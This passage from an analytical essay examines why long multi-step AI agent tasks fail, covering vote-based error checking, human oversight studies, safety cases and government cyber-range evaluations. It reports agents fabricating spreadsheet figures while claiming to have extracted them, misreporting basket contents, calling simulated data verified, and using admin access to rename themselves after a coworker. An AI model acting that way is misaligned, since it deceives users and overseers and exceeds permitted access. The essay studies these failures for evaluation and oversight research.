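Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took frequent checking to its limit. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

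The MAKER system makes a new call to a language model for every move. The model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. The model doesn't have to read the history of the game, so the length of that history and any old mistakes in it can't affect the model's answer.

MAKER checks each move by voting. It asks the model the same question several times and accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other answer. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

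P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the booking agent could vote this way with k = 3, its error rate would fall from 5% per step to about 0.015%. It would have a 99.3% chance of completing all 50 steps, using roughly 167 votes. These figures assume that errors in different votes are independent.

For the puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason in writing before it answers. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, calling the model once per move would give almost no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. MAKER required a lead of three and made every move correctly.

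As in the n/p^m formula, the cost grows exponentially only with the number of steps between checks. If each call makes one move, the expected cost of a task with s moves grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of moves. If each call makes m moves before a vote, the cost is also divided by p^(m−1), because all m moves must be right for the correct answers to match. At an error rate of one in a thousand, voting every 10,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on each one.

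The votes were nearly but not fully independent. When the researchers tested 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, the model got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced this problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were a sign of confusion, and roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong.

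The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to apply it. A short description contains everything the model needs to know about the current position. Under the strategy, each position has one correct next move, so votes are easy to compare. The moves are similar, so the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. A wrong vote also does no damage, because the model only writes moves down.

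Few of these conditions hold for the flight booking. Two agents might word equally good searches differently, so their votes wouldn't match. If the airline's page explains its baggage rules confusingly, every copy of the model may misread them the same way. Voting makes matters worse if the model is usually wrong and all the wrong votes agree. With a 40% success rate, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time.

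Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they have the insight to make one. They also had models divide up the task themselves, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but they leave open which important tasks can't easily be divided this way. Combining answers also doesn't always help as much as it did here. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, combining several answers from a model didn't reproduce the gains from using a larger one.

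### Missed errors

The n/p^m formula assumes that a check finds every error. Suppose instead that each check misses 20% of the stretches that contain an error, and that the agent redoes only the stretches that are caught. With a single check at the end, 29% of the bookings that pass are correct. This rises to 53% with a check every ten steps and 59% with a check at every step. More frequent checks save work and make the result more reliable, but the errors they miss remain in the result.

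Agents also have to act on the errors they notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

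A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs, and the agents responded to some difficulty in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Often the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The study included only failed runs, which leaves out any that a response rescued, so these results don't show that such responses rarely work. Claude, a language model, made all the annotations, and the researchers haven't yet measured how well its annotations agree with people's.

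Going back to an earlier state doesn't help if the cause of the error is still there. Wang and colleagues judged from the records, without rerunning the tasks, that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they attributed the error to the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If the booking agent plans to search for the wrong month and the first check misses this, every later attempt will start from the same wrong plan.

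### False alarms

A check can also reject correct work. If the colleague checks every ten steps and wrongly rejects 20% of the correct stretches, the agent has to repeat those stretches, and the expected work rises from 84 steps to 104. The repeated steps waste time but don't make the booking wrong.

False alarms do more harm if the colleague changes a correct step into a wrong one. If the colleague repairs 80% of the agent's errors but also spoils 1% of its correct steps, the chance of a correct booking falls from 60.5% to 37%. If the colleague spoils more than about 4%, the booking is less likely to succeed than with no check. A better agent leaves the colleague fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to spoil, so the colleague has to spoil a smaller share of them for the check to help.

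### Irreversible actions

Some actions can't be undone by restoring an earlier state. If the agent pays for the wrong flight, going back to the step before payment doesn't bring the money back, so the colleague has to check the booking before the agent pays. In Ross and colleagues' terms, u is small while the agent can still choose another flight, and large once it has bought a nonrefundable ticket.

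Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

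Going back can even cause new damage. For example, an agent that returns to a point before a payment may pay again. Payment services often prevent this by recognising repeated requests, but a language model writes each request anew, so the second may differ enough from the first to go through. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated don't show how common such damage is, because almost none of those agents changed anything outside their test environment.

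### Steps the agent cannot do

Repeating a stretch works only if the agent sometimes gets it right. If it fails the same step on every attempt, the expected amount of work is infinite, however often the colleague checks.

A very difficult step can be almost as bad if the checks are far apart. Suppose the agent works out the discount correctly only 10% of the time and gets nine other steps right 95% of the time. With one check after all ten steps, the agent needs 159 steps on average, because every time it gets the discount wrong, it must repeat the other nine steps too. With a check after each step, it needs fewer than 20. Checks are therefore most useful immediately before and after the hardest steps.

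If the agent never works out the discount, the colleague has to do it. A colleague who can see that the discount is wrong but can't calculate the right one can prevent a bad booking, but the trip still won't be booked correctly.

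## How well do people check an agent's steps in practice?

In the booking example, the colleague finds 80% of the agent's errors and can always fix them. Several experiments have compared how the same agent does alone and with help.

In *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025), people watched an agent use a web browser. The agent displayed each action and took it after five seconds unless the person stopped it. The person could then take over for as many steps as they liked and hand control back. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system that shows the user its plan before starting and asks for help when it gets stuck. In the main test of its collaboration features, a second language model played the user. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. An expert freelancer graded only the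 finished work, not the intermediate steps, and explained what was wrong with it before the agent tried again.

| Experiment and model | Who helped | When | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues, GPT-4o | Three of the researchers | At any step | 48% | 95% |
| Ou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Three of the researchers | At any step | 4% | 81% |
| *Magentic-UI*, GPT-4o | Simulated user, stronger model | On the plan and on request | 30.3% | 42.6% |
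| *Magentic-UI*, GPT-4o | Simulated user, same model with notes on the task | On the plan and on request | 30.3% | 51.9% |
| Yi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Expert freelancers | Once, on the finished work | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Yi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert freelancers | Once, on the finished work | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| Yi and colleagues, GPT-5 | Expert freelancers | Once, on the finished work | 19.6% | 33.5% |

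### Watching every step

The browser experiment comes closest to having people check every step. It used 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. With GPT-4o, people did only 1.14 of the 7.5 steps in an average task, or 15%. Without an agent, they took 9.9 steps and succeeded 89% of the time.

The product rule explains these figures fairly well. On its own, the agent took about 5.5 steps per task and succeeded 48% of the time, which implies that it got each step right 87% of the time. At that rate, it would make an average of 0.8 errors in the 6.4 steps it took when someone was watching. People stepped in 0.73 times per task and did about one and a half steps each time. These few corrections could nearly double the success rate because the agent made few errors, and most of them would have ruined the task.

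With the much weaker Llama model, people did almost half of the steps, and people and the agent together still succeeded less often than people working alone. The agent itself successfully finished only 5% of the tasks.

The people in this experiment were three of the researchers, who knew the system well. The difference between 95% and 89% is less than two tasks out of 27, so it is weak evidence that a person with an agent does better than a person alone. Ou and colleagues also counted steps rather than minutes, and someone who has to check every action before it happens may save little time even if they rarely step in. The errors they describe were also easy to see. People typically stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order.

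Ordinary users differ in how closely they watch an agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) collected 400 runs by real users, who ranged from supervising passively to sharing the work throughout. Models trained on these records became much better at predicting when a user would step in. An agent that used such predictions raised users' satisfaction by 36.8%, but satisfied users may still accept wrong results.

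### Simulated users and real ones

*Magentic-UI* used two simulated users to answer its agents' questions about 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that often requires web searches and other tools. One was o4-mini, a stronger model than the GPT-4o that ran the agents. The other was GPT-4o with a human-written plan for each task. The agents asked for help in only 4.3% of the tasks with the first user and 10% with the second, which seems very little for gains of 12 and 22 percentage points.

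But besides answering questions, the simulated users commented on plans and supplied a final answer whenever the agents gave none. The user with the written plan supplied one in 18% of the tasks, and its plan often contained the correct answer. It had instructions not to give the answer away, but still did so in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves. Much of the 22-point gain may therefore come from supplied answers rather than corrected steps.

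*Magentic-UI* calls these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. That would be true if real users were as attentive and knowledgeable as the simulated ones. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that real users of the same system missed a great deal. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

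Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, even though the people overseeing the agent had a full record of its actions and could intervene whenever they wanted. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium pass task. The researchers did not run the agent alone on these tasks, so we don't know how many other errors people prevented.

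### Feedback on finished work

The freelancers in Yi and colleagues' experiment judged each job against 5 to 20 criteria that experts had written for it. A job counted as complete only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. When the agents retried failed jobs with feedback, they completed 18% to 23% of them.

This gain may have come from the content of the feedback, the second attempt itself, or both. Agents often fail a task on one attempt and complete it on another, and the experiment had no comparison group that tried again without feedback. In real work, though, a second attempt is useful only if someone knows that the first one failed, and the freelancers provided that knowledge.

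About four in five of the retried jobs failed again, even after an expert told the agent what was wrong. Results varied by the kind of work. With feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 went from completing 9 of 14 data science jobs to completing 13, but only from 21% to 27% of administrative support jobs. The agents had no web access, so feedback could not help with jobs that needed the web. All the researchers work for Upwork, whose business depends on demand for human freelancers.

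### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers much longer tasks, which the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

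A researcher may intervene to correct the agent, to answer a question, or because they have a new idea halfway through. We therefore can't tell from the figure how many of these tasks would have failed without help.

The futurist Ramez Naam takes a more sceptical view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He reads OpenAI's data as showing that the 80% horizon without help stayed near 15 minutes. That horizon is hard to infer from the data because people could step in whenever they liked. Counting every task with an intervention as a failure makes the estimate too short, because the agent might have recovered by itself. Leaving those tasks out makes it too long, because the remaining tasks are the ones that were going well.

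A four-hour task contains 16 stretches of 15 minutes. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each stretch, the product rule gives it a 3% chance of completing all 16. OpenAI's wording suggests that a good share of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, perhaps nearly half, needed no intervention. Unless agents succeeded at very few tasks of this length, they completed more than 3% of them unaided. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this result, as it does in METR's data.

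Agents that often need help can still save a lot of time. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) contrasts Naam's argument with a later METR report on Anthropic, which relies on data the public can't see and includes a guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in AI progress. The two positions are compatible, because a researcher who steps in several times a day may still get much more done than one who works without agents.

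### What a checker has to know

Recognising a wrong result is often easier than producing a right one. For example, a wrong date on a booking confirmation is easy to spot. But checking whether the agent chose the cheapest of 15 suitable flights means comparing them all again, and a colleague who looks only at the agent's work won't find out if it overlooked a sixteenth.

Omissions caused many of the errors that people missed in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, and the list looked no different from a complete one. One participant in a later study said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

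People who notice an error may still fail to correct it. In six of the twelve aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

A person who can do the step that blocks the agent is far more useful. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, describes an agent that failed a data analysis because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and did the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is a single example, and the failure was unusually easy to diagnose because the agent never got past the first stage.

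Novices may not know how to fix an error. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices carried out a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. Just 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the core sequence. The novices did the work and the models advised them, so the trial didn't test how well people check an agent. It does show that having a person at every step isn't enough to stop errors from compounding. The person must also be able to tell when a step has gone wrong and know how to fix it.

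The trial provides less evidence about whether the models helped. Its main measure was all or nothing, so someone who failed only the last task counted the same as someone who failed the first. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the usual approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so help from a model could have made completion much rarer or nearly three times as common.

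Results on the separate tasks are more informative. Hong and colleagues estimate that novices with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. Gains multiply over a sequence, so if help made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three tasks, completing all three would be 2.7 times as likely. That is close to the upper limit of what is consistent with four successes against five, so a gain of this size at every task is unlikely but possible. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

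### Errors that look reasonable

People also accept wrong results that they could have recognised. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve new participants to judge whether an agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Each participant judged four answers with the agent's ordinary record of text and screenshots, and four with an improved display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence.

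Participants gave the right verdict 73% of the time with the ordinary record and 77% with the improved display, taking just under four minutes per answer in both cases. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in each case. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the improved display.

The new display did make people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence in these cases rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The display added these ticks based on the agent's own report, even when that report was wrong.

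Suppose the colleague who checks the flight booking catches 13 of every 24 wrong results, as these participants did, and never rejects a correct one. If they check only the finished booking and the agent starts again after each rejection, about 15% of the bookings they approve will be correct. If they could find and repair the same share of errors at every step, the success rate would be 31%. Both are far better than the 7.7% success rate without checking, but still too low to satisfy a customer. The share of errors people catch in single steps could be higher or lower, because the participants judged whole answers.

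One reason people accept wrong answers is that the method looks sensible. In the second study, participants who had approved a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. When the display showed that process as a flowchart, participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% when it listed requirements and assumptions. The displays came with different questions, though, which may explain some of the difference. Participants in the third study often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

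The agent's own description of its work can also be false. In one case from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, an agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A summary of its steps still listed the data as extracted from the receipts. To catch this, a checker would have had to compare the bills with the spreadsheet. Similarly, in the pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket and the user believed it, but the basket contained two.

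More expertise and more time don't solve the problem completely. The software engineer who labelled runs for Shen and colleagues found no mistake in 7 of 30 failed runs. More generally, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

### The cost of checking

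Checking an agent's work takes time. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, people who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who worked without it. People who handed over the whole task and then reviewed the result were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to verify and debug work they had not done themselves. These figures are weak evidence of cause and effect, because only about 6% of the human workflows involved handing over the whole task, and less experienced workers were more likely to do it.

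Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the value of the task. Yi and colleagues calculate the value above which extra help pays for itself:

V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L)

Here c_H and s_H are the cost and success rate with help, and c_L and s_L are the cost and success rate without it. Feedback raised GPT-5's success rate by 14 percentage points, so if the review and second attempt together cost $10, they pay off on jobs worth more than about $71. The formula counts a failed job as worth nothing. If someone might use a wrong result and suffer a loss, checking also pays off on less valuable jobs.

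Agents can also produce more work than people have time to check. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. If its researchers spent one minute checking every three minutes of agent work, checking would fill their whole workday. They must therefore leave most steps unchecked or rely on automatic tests and other models.

Other models are not yet a good substitute for people in finding the first mistake in a run. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, and the best found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. A much smaller model that they trained for this purpose did better. When it chose between several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing this way requires only that one attempt succeeded, so the model didn't have to find a mistake for the agent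 to repair.

Some users prefer to check only the most important steps. In *Magentic-UI*'s user study, four of the twelve participants supported having to approve risky actions such as payments, while six saw no need to approve adding an item to a basket. One said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". But a user who checks only the payment page can catch a wrong date there and still miss that the agent misread the baggage allowance.

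## What does a low end-to-end score show about what a model can do?

An agent that completes 1% of its long tasks without help is not ready to work alone. People often also conclude that the model lacks the skills the tasks require. The product rule provides a rough test of that conclusion, because we can also use it to estimate the step success rate from the score.

### From the score back to the steps

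If an agent completes a share s of tasks that have n equal, independent steps, then pⁿ = s, and so

p = s^(1/n)

If booking a flight takes 50 steps (n = 50), an agent that books the right one once in a hundred attempts (s = 0.01) would still get about 91% of its steps right (p = 0.912).

Evaluators seldom run a long task a hundred times, since one run can take hours. Suppose the agent fails all of ten runs. If its true success rate is s, the chance of ten failures is (1 − s)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when s reaches 26%, so 26% is the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate. Over 50 steps, that limit corresponds to a step success rate of 0.97, which is higher than the booking agent's. A hundred failures in a row would lower the limit to 3% and the corresponding step success rate to 0.93. After a thousand, the step success rate could still be as high as 0.89.

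| Necessary steps | p if 10% of runs succeed | p if 1% of runs succeed | Highest p after ten failures in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.973 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.987 |
| 500 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

The last column gives only upper limits. An agent that can't do anything right also fails ten times out of ten.

### Why the result doesn't measure competence

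The calculation needs the number of necessary steps, which evaluators rarely know. A 1% score corresponds to a step success rate of 63% if the task has ten necessary steps and 99% if it has 500.

The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. When they aren't, it gives the geometric mean of their success rates, the single rate that would produce the same score if it applied to every step. An agent that always completes 49 steps but completes the fiftieth only 1% of the time scores 1%, so the formula again gives 0.912, although the arithmetic mean of the agent's success rates is 98%. If the fiftieth step is blocked, both the score and the formula's result are zero, however good the agent is at the other steps.

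Repairs distort the result in the other direction, making the agent look more accurate at each step than it is. A 1% score over 50 steps implies a fatal error at 8.8% of steps. If the agent repairs half of its errors, it makes errors at 17.6% of steps and gets only about 82% right at the first try.

GPT-4's score of 0.6% on the travel-planning test was a poor guide to how far language models were from producing acceptable plans. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and about 65% in the best case when combined with outside programs that checked their plans. Part of that gain came from better models, so it doesn't show what GPT-4 could have done with the same checks.

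An agent with a low score may therefore be weak throughout or excellent at almost every step. Where the runs fail is more informative. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time, two failed runs go wrong at the same step only 3% of the time, and three do so about once in a thousand. If ten runs all fail at the same step, that step must be much harder than the others. Testers can then test the agent on that step alone many times, and start further runs just after it to see whether the agent can do the rest. To find out how useful the agent is to a person, they have to include a person in the test.

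### A simulated network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test called "The Last Ones" that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers ten runs each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 runs, which no model had done before.

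If every run stops at its first failure and the step success rate is constant, the agent completes the first step with probability p, the first two with probability p², and so on. The average number of completed steps is the sum of these probabilities:

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

For an average of 16 steps, p has to be about 0.953. At that rate, the agent would finish all 32 steps in 22% of runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none.

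Later results allow the same comparison for other models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten. The most capable US models reached 28.5 steps on average, and the most capable models, presumably the same ones, finished 6 and 7 runs in ten.

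| Model | Average steps completed | Step success rate implied | Completions expected in ten runs | Completions recorded in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.958 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 0.976 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 0.993 | 8.0 | 6 and 7 |

Any one of these shortfalls could be due to chance. A model with a 22% chance of finishing each run will finish none of ten runs 9% of the time. But all five counts are lower than expected, so assuming a constant rate probably overestimates how often agents finish.

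Steps of unequal difficulty would explain this. According to TechInformed, the steps are checkpoints in a largely sequential chain, and the later ones require longer series of actions and more specialist knowledge. If runs are more likely to fail at the later steps, fewer will finish than the average number of steps completed suggests.

Runs don't stop at the first failure either, because an agent that fails to get past a checkpoint can try again until it runs out of tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. The 0.953 is therefore closer to the chance of getting past a checkpoint within the token budget than to the chance of choosing one action correctly.

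The success rate also depends on the unit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form 9 milestones, and it scores progress by milestone in data with five runs per model. This suggests setting n to 9. A 22% chance of finishing then corresponds to a success rate of 0.84 per milestone, compared with 0.953 per step. The rate per command would be higher than either, because a single step can take many commands.

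An average also doesn't show where individual runs end. An agent with a constant success rate of 0.953 per step would average about 16 of 32 steps, but about a third of its runs would complete fewer than eight steps and more than a fifth would complete all 32. An agent that always got stuck at step 17 would have the same average.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though the two did about equally well on AISI's tests of separate skills. AISI says that results like this can't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or is bad at planning and carrying out long tasks.

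When an agent fails early in a task, its score also doesn't show how well it could have done the later steps. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished AISI's other test network, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers.

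AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. It also reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement well. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for 3 completions in ten and 26% to 88% for 6, so the gain on The Last Ones alone could be chance. A real improvement is more likely because the later version also finished Cooling Tower.

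### A harder network: from no completions to all

AISI's next test network, Zero Energy, is better protected, and its designers did not plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

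GPT-5.6 Sol failed end to end despite generally strong individual skills. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, it succeeded 94% of the time on single challenges in simulated network attacks and 85% of the time in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% in both categories for the newer model. Irregular's challenges are not the steps of AISI's network, but the results show that two models can differ only slightly in separate skills even when one completes every end-to-end attempt and the other completes none.

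The product rule could account for such a jump. Over 50 steps, a success rate of 85% per step gives an overall rate of 0.03%, 94% gives 4.5%, and 99.8% gives 90%. But Zero Energy may instead have required something that GPT-5.6 Sol could not do at all. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier test networks. This makes the second explanation more likely, though a list of the points where GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck would be better evidence.

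### Inability arguments

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe in some respect because tests show it cannot do the harmful task. A developer can use one in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

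*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. An argument that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe holds only while the system lacks that ability. Systems with much more dangerous capabilities would need a different kind of argument, either that safeguards work or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

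When the evidence is a low score, it matters which conditions a claim covers. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was not capable of successfully attacking fully hardened targets, yet the same model completed AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, every time. Both findings may be right, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Neither result shows how the model would perform against hardened networks in general.

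*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), outlines such an argument for cyberattacks. Under this template, developers start with risk models, which describe how harm could come about. They derive proxy tasks from each risk model to stand in for the harm, then choose the test conditions and connect the results to the main claim. If a risk model involves a criminal who steers the agent and corrects its mistakes, a test in which the agent works alone is a poor proxy.

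A low end-to-end score supports the claim that the model cannot do the harmful task alone. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the model gives no uplift, meaning that a person who checks its work does no better with the model than without it. The score provides almost no evidence about uplift, because the test doesn't measure how well a person does with or without the model.

In the booking example, the agent completes 7.7% of its bookings when it works alone and 60.5% when a colleague repairs four out of five of its errors. A tester could not predict this improvement from the 7.7% score alone.

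The scores for The Last Ones leave the same question open. Claude Opus 4.6 completes an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and that average could come from very different abilities. If the model gets past each step 95.3% of the time, it would reach the end if a person did each step it failed, which would be 1.5 steps on average. If it can do the first 16 steps and none of the rest, the person would have to do 16 steps, all of them in the more specialised half.

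Even without expert help, a low success rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap and success is easy to recognise. An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so a hundred would cost about $8,500. This calculation assumes every attempt has the same chance and failures have no consequences. Setting off an alarm had no effect in AISI's test, but in a real network one clumsy attempt could alert the defenders and spoil the rest.

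### How OpenAI treats the difference

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model that July, uses end-to-end test results cautiously. GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but it could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework, but still treated it as "High" and added safeguards.

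These decisions fit the distinction between working alone and helping a person. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of complete attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Repeated failure in autonomous tests is evidence against either ability, but it doesn't show that the parts a model can produce are useless to a person. An end-to-end score gives no credit for half an exploit, even though it may be very useful to someone who can write the rest.

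AISI's later tests supported OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out such an attack alone, at least under those conditions. AISI didn't measure how much any of the models could help a human attacker, but it said that human guidance, better software around the model or a larger budget could improve the results. It called the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

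OpenAI also uses the length of the chain as a defence. It argues in its system card that severe harm requires many successful steps, so it places barriers throughout the chain. If ten steps each had a barrier that independently stopped 20% of attempts, only 11% of attempts would get through. But that figure holds only if a blocked attacker has to give up or start again. An attacker who can keep retrying the blocked step, or do it without the model, is much more likely to succeed. OpenAI's systems look for unsafe patterns both within and across conversations, which could make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

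### Testing people and agents on the same tasks

A trial with human participants measures uplift more directly, but it doesn't measure what the model can do alone. The research organisation RAND had people attempt hacking exercises with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises, even with eight hours to work on them.

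Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that runs Claude models as agents, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

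Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show how quickly a finding of no uplift can become outdated. People may also get less out of a model than it could achieve alone, for example by misunderstanding its advice or stopping too soon. To rule out both dangers, a developer needs both kinds of test.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved RAND's separate exercises with hardly any supervision but didn't finish AISI's 32-step chain in any of ten runs. The exercises and the chain differ in difficulty as well as length, so this isn't a clean test of the product rule. Still, the chain result alone would have been a poor guide to how much the model could help a novice with a smaller task.

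### When a low score is reassuring

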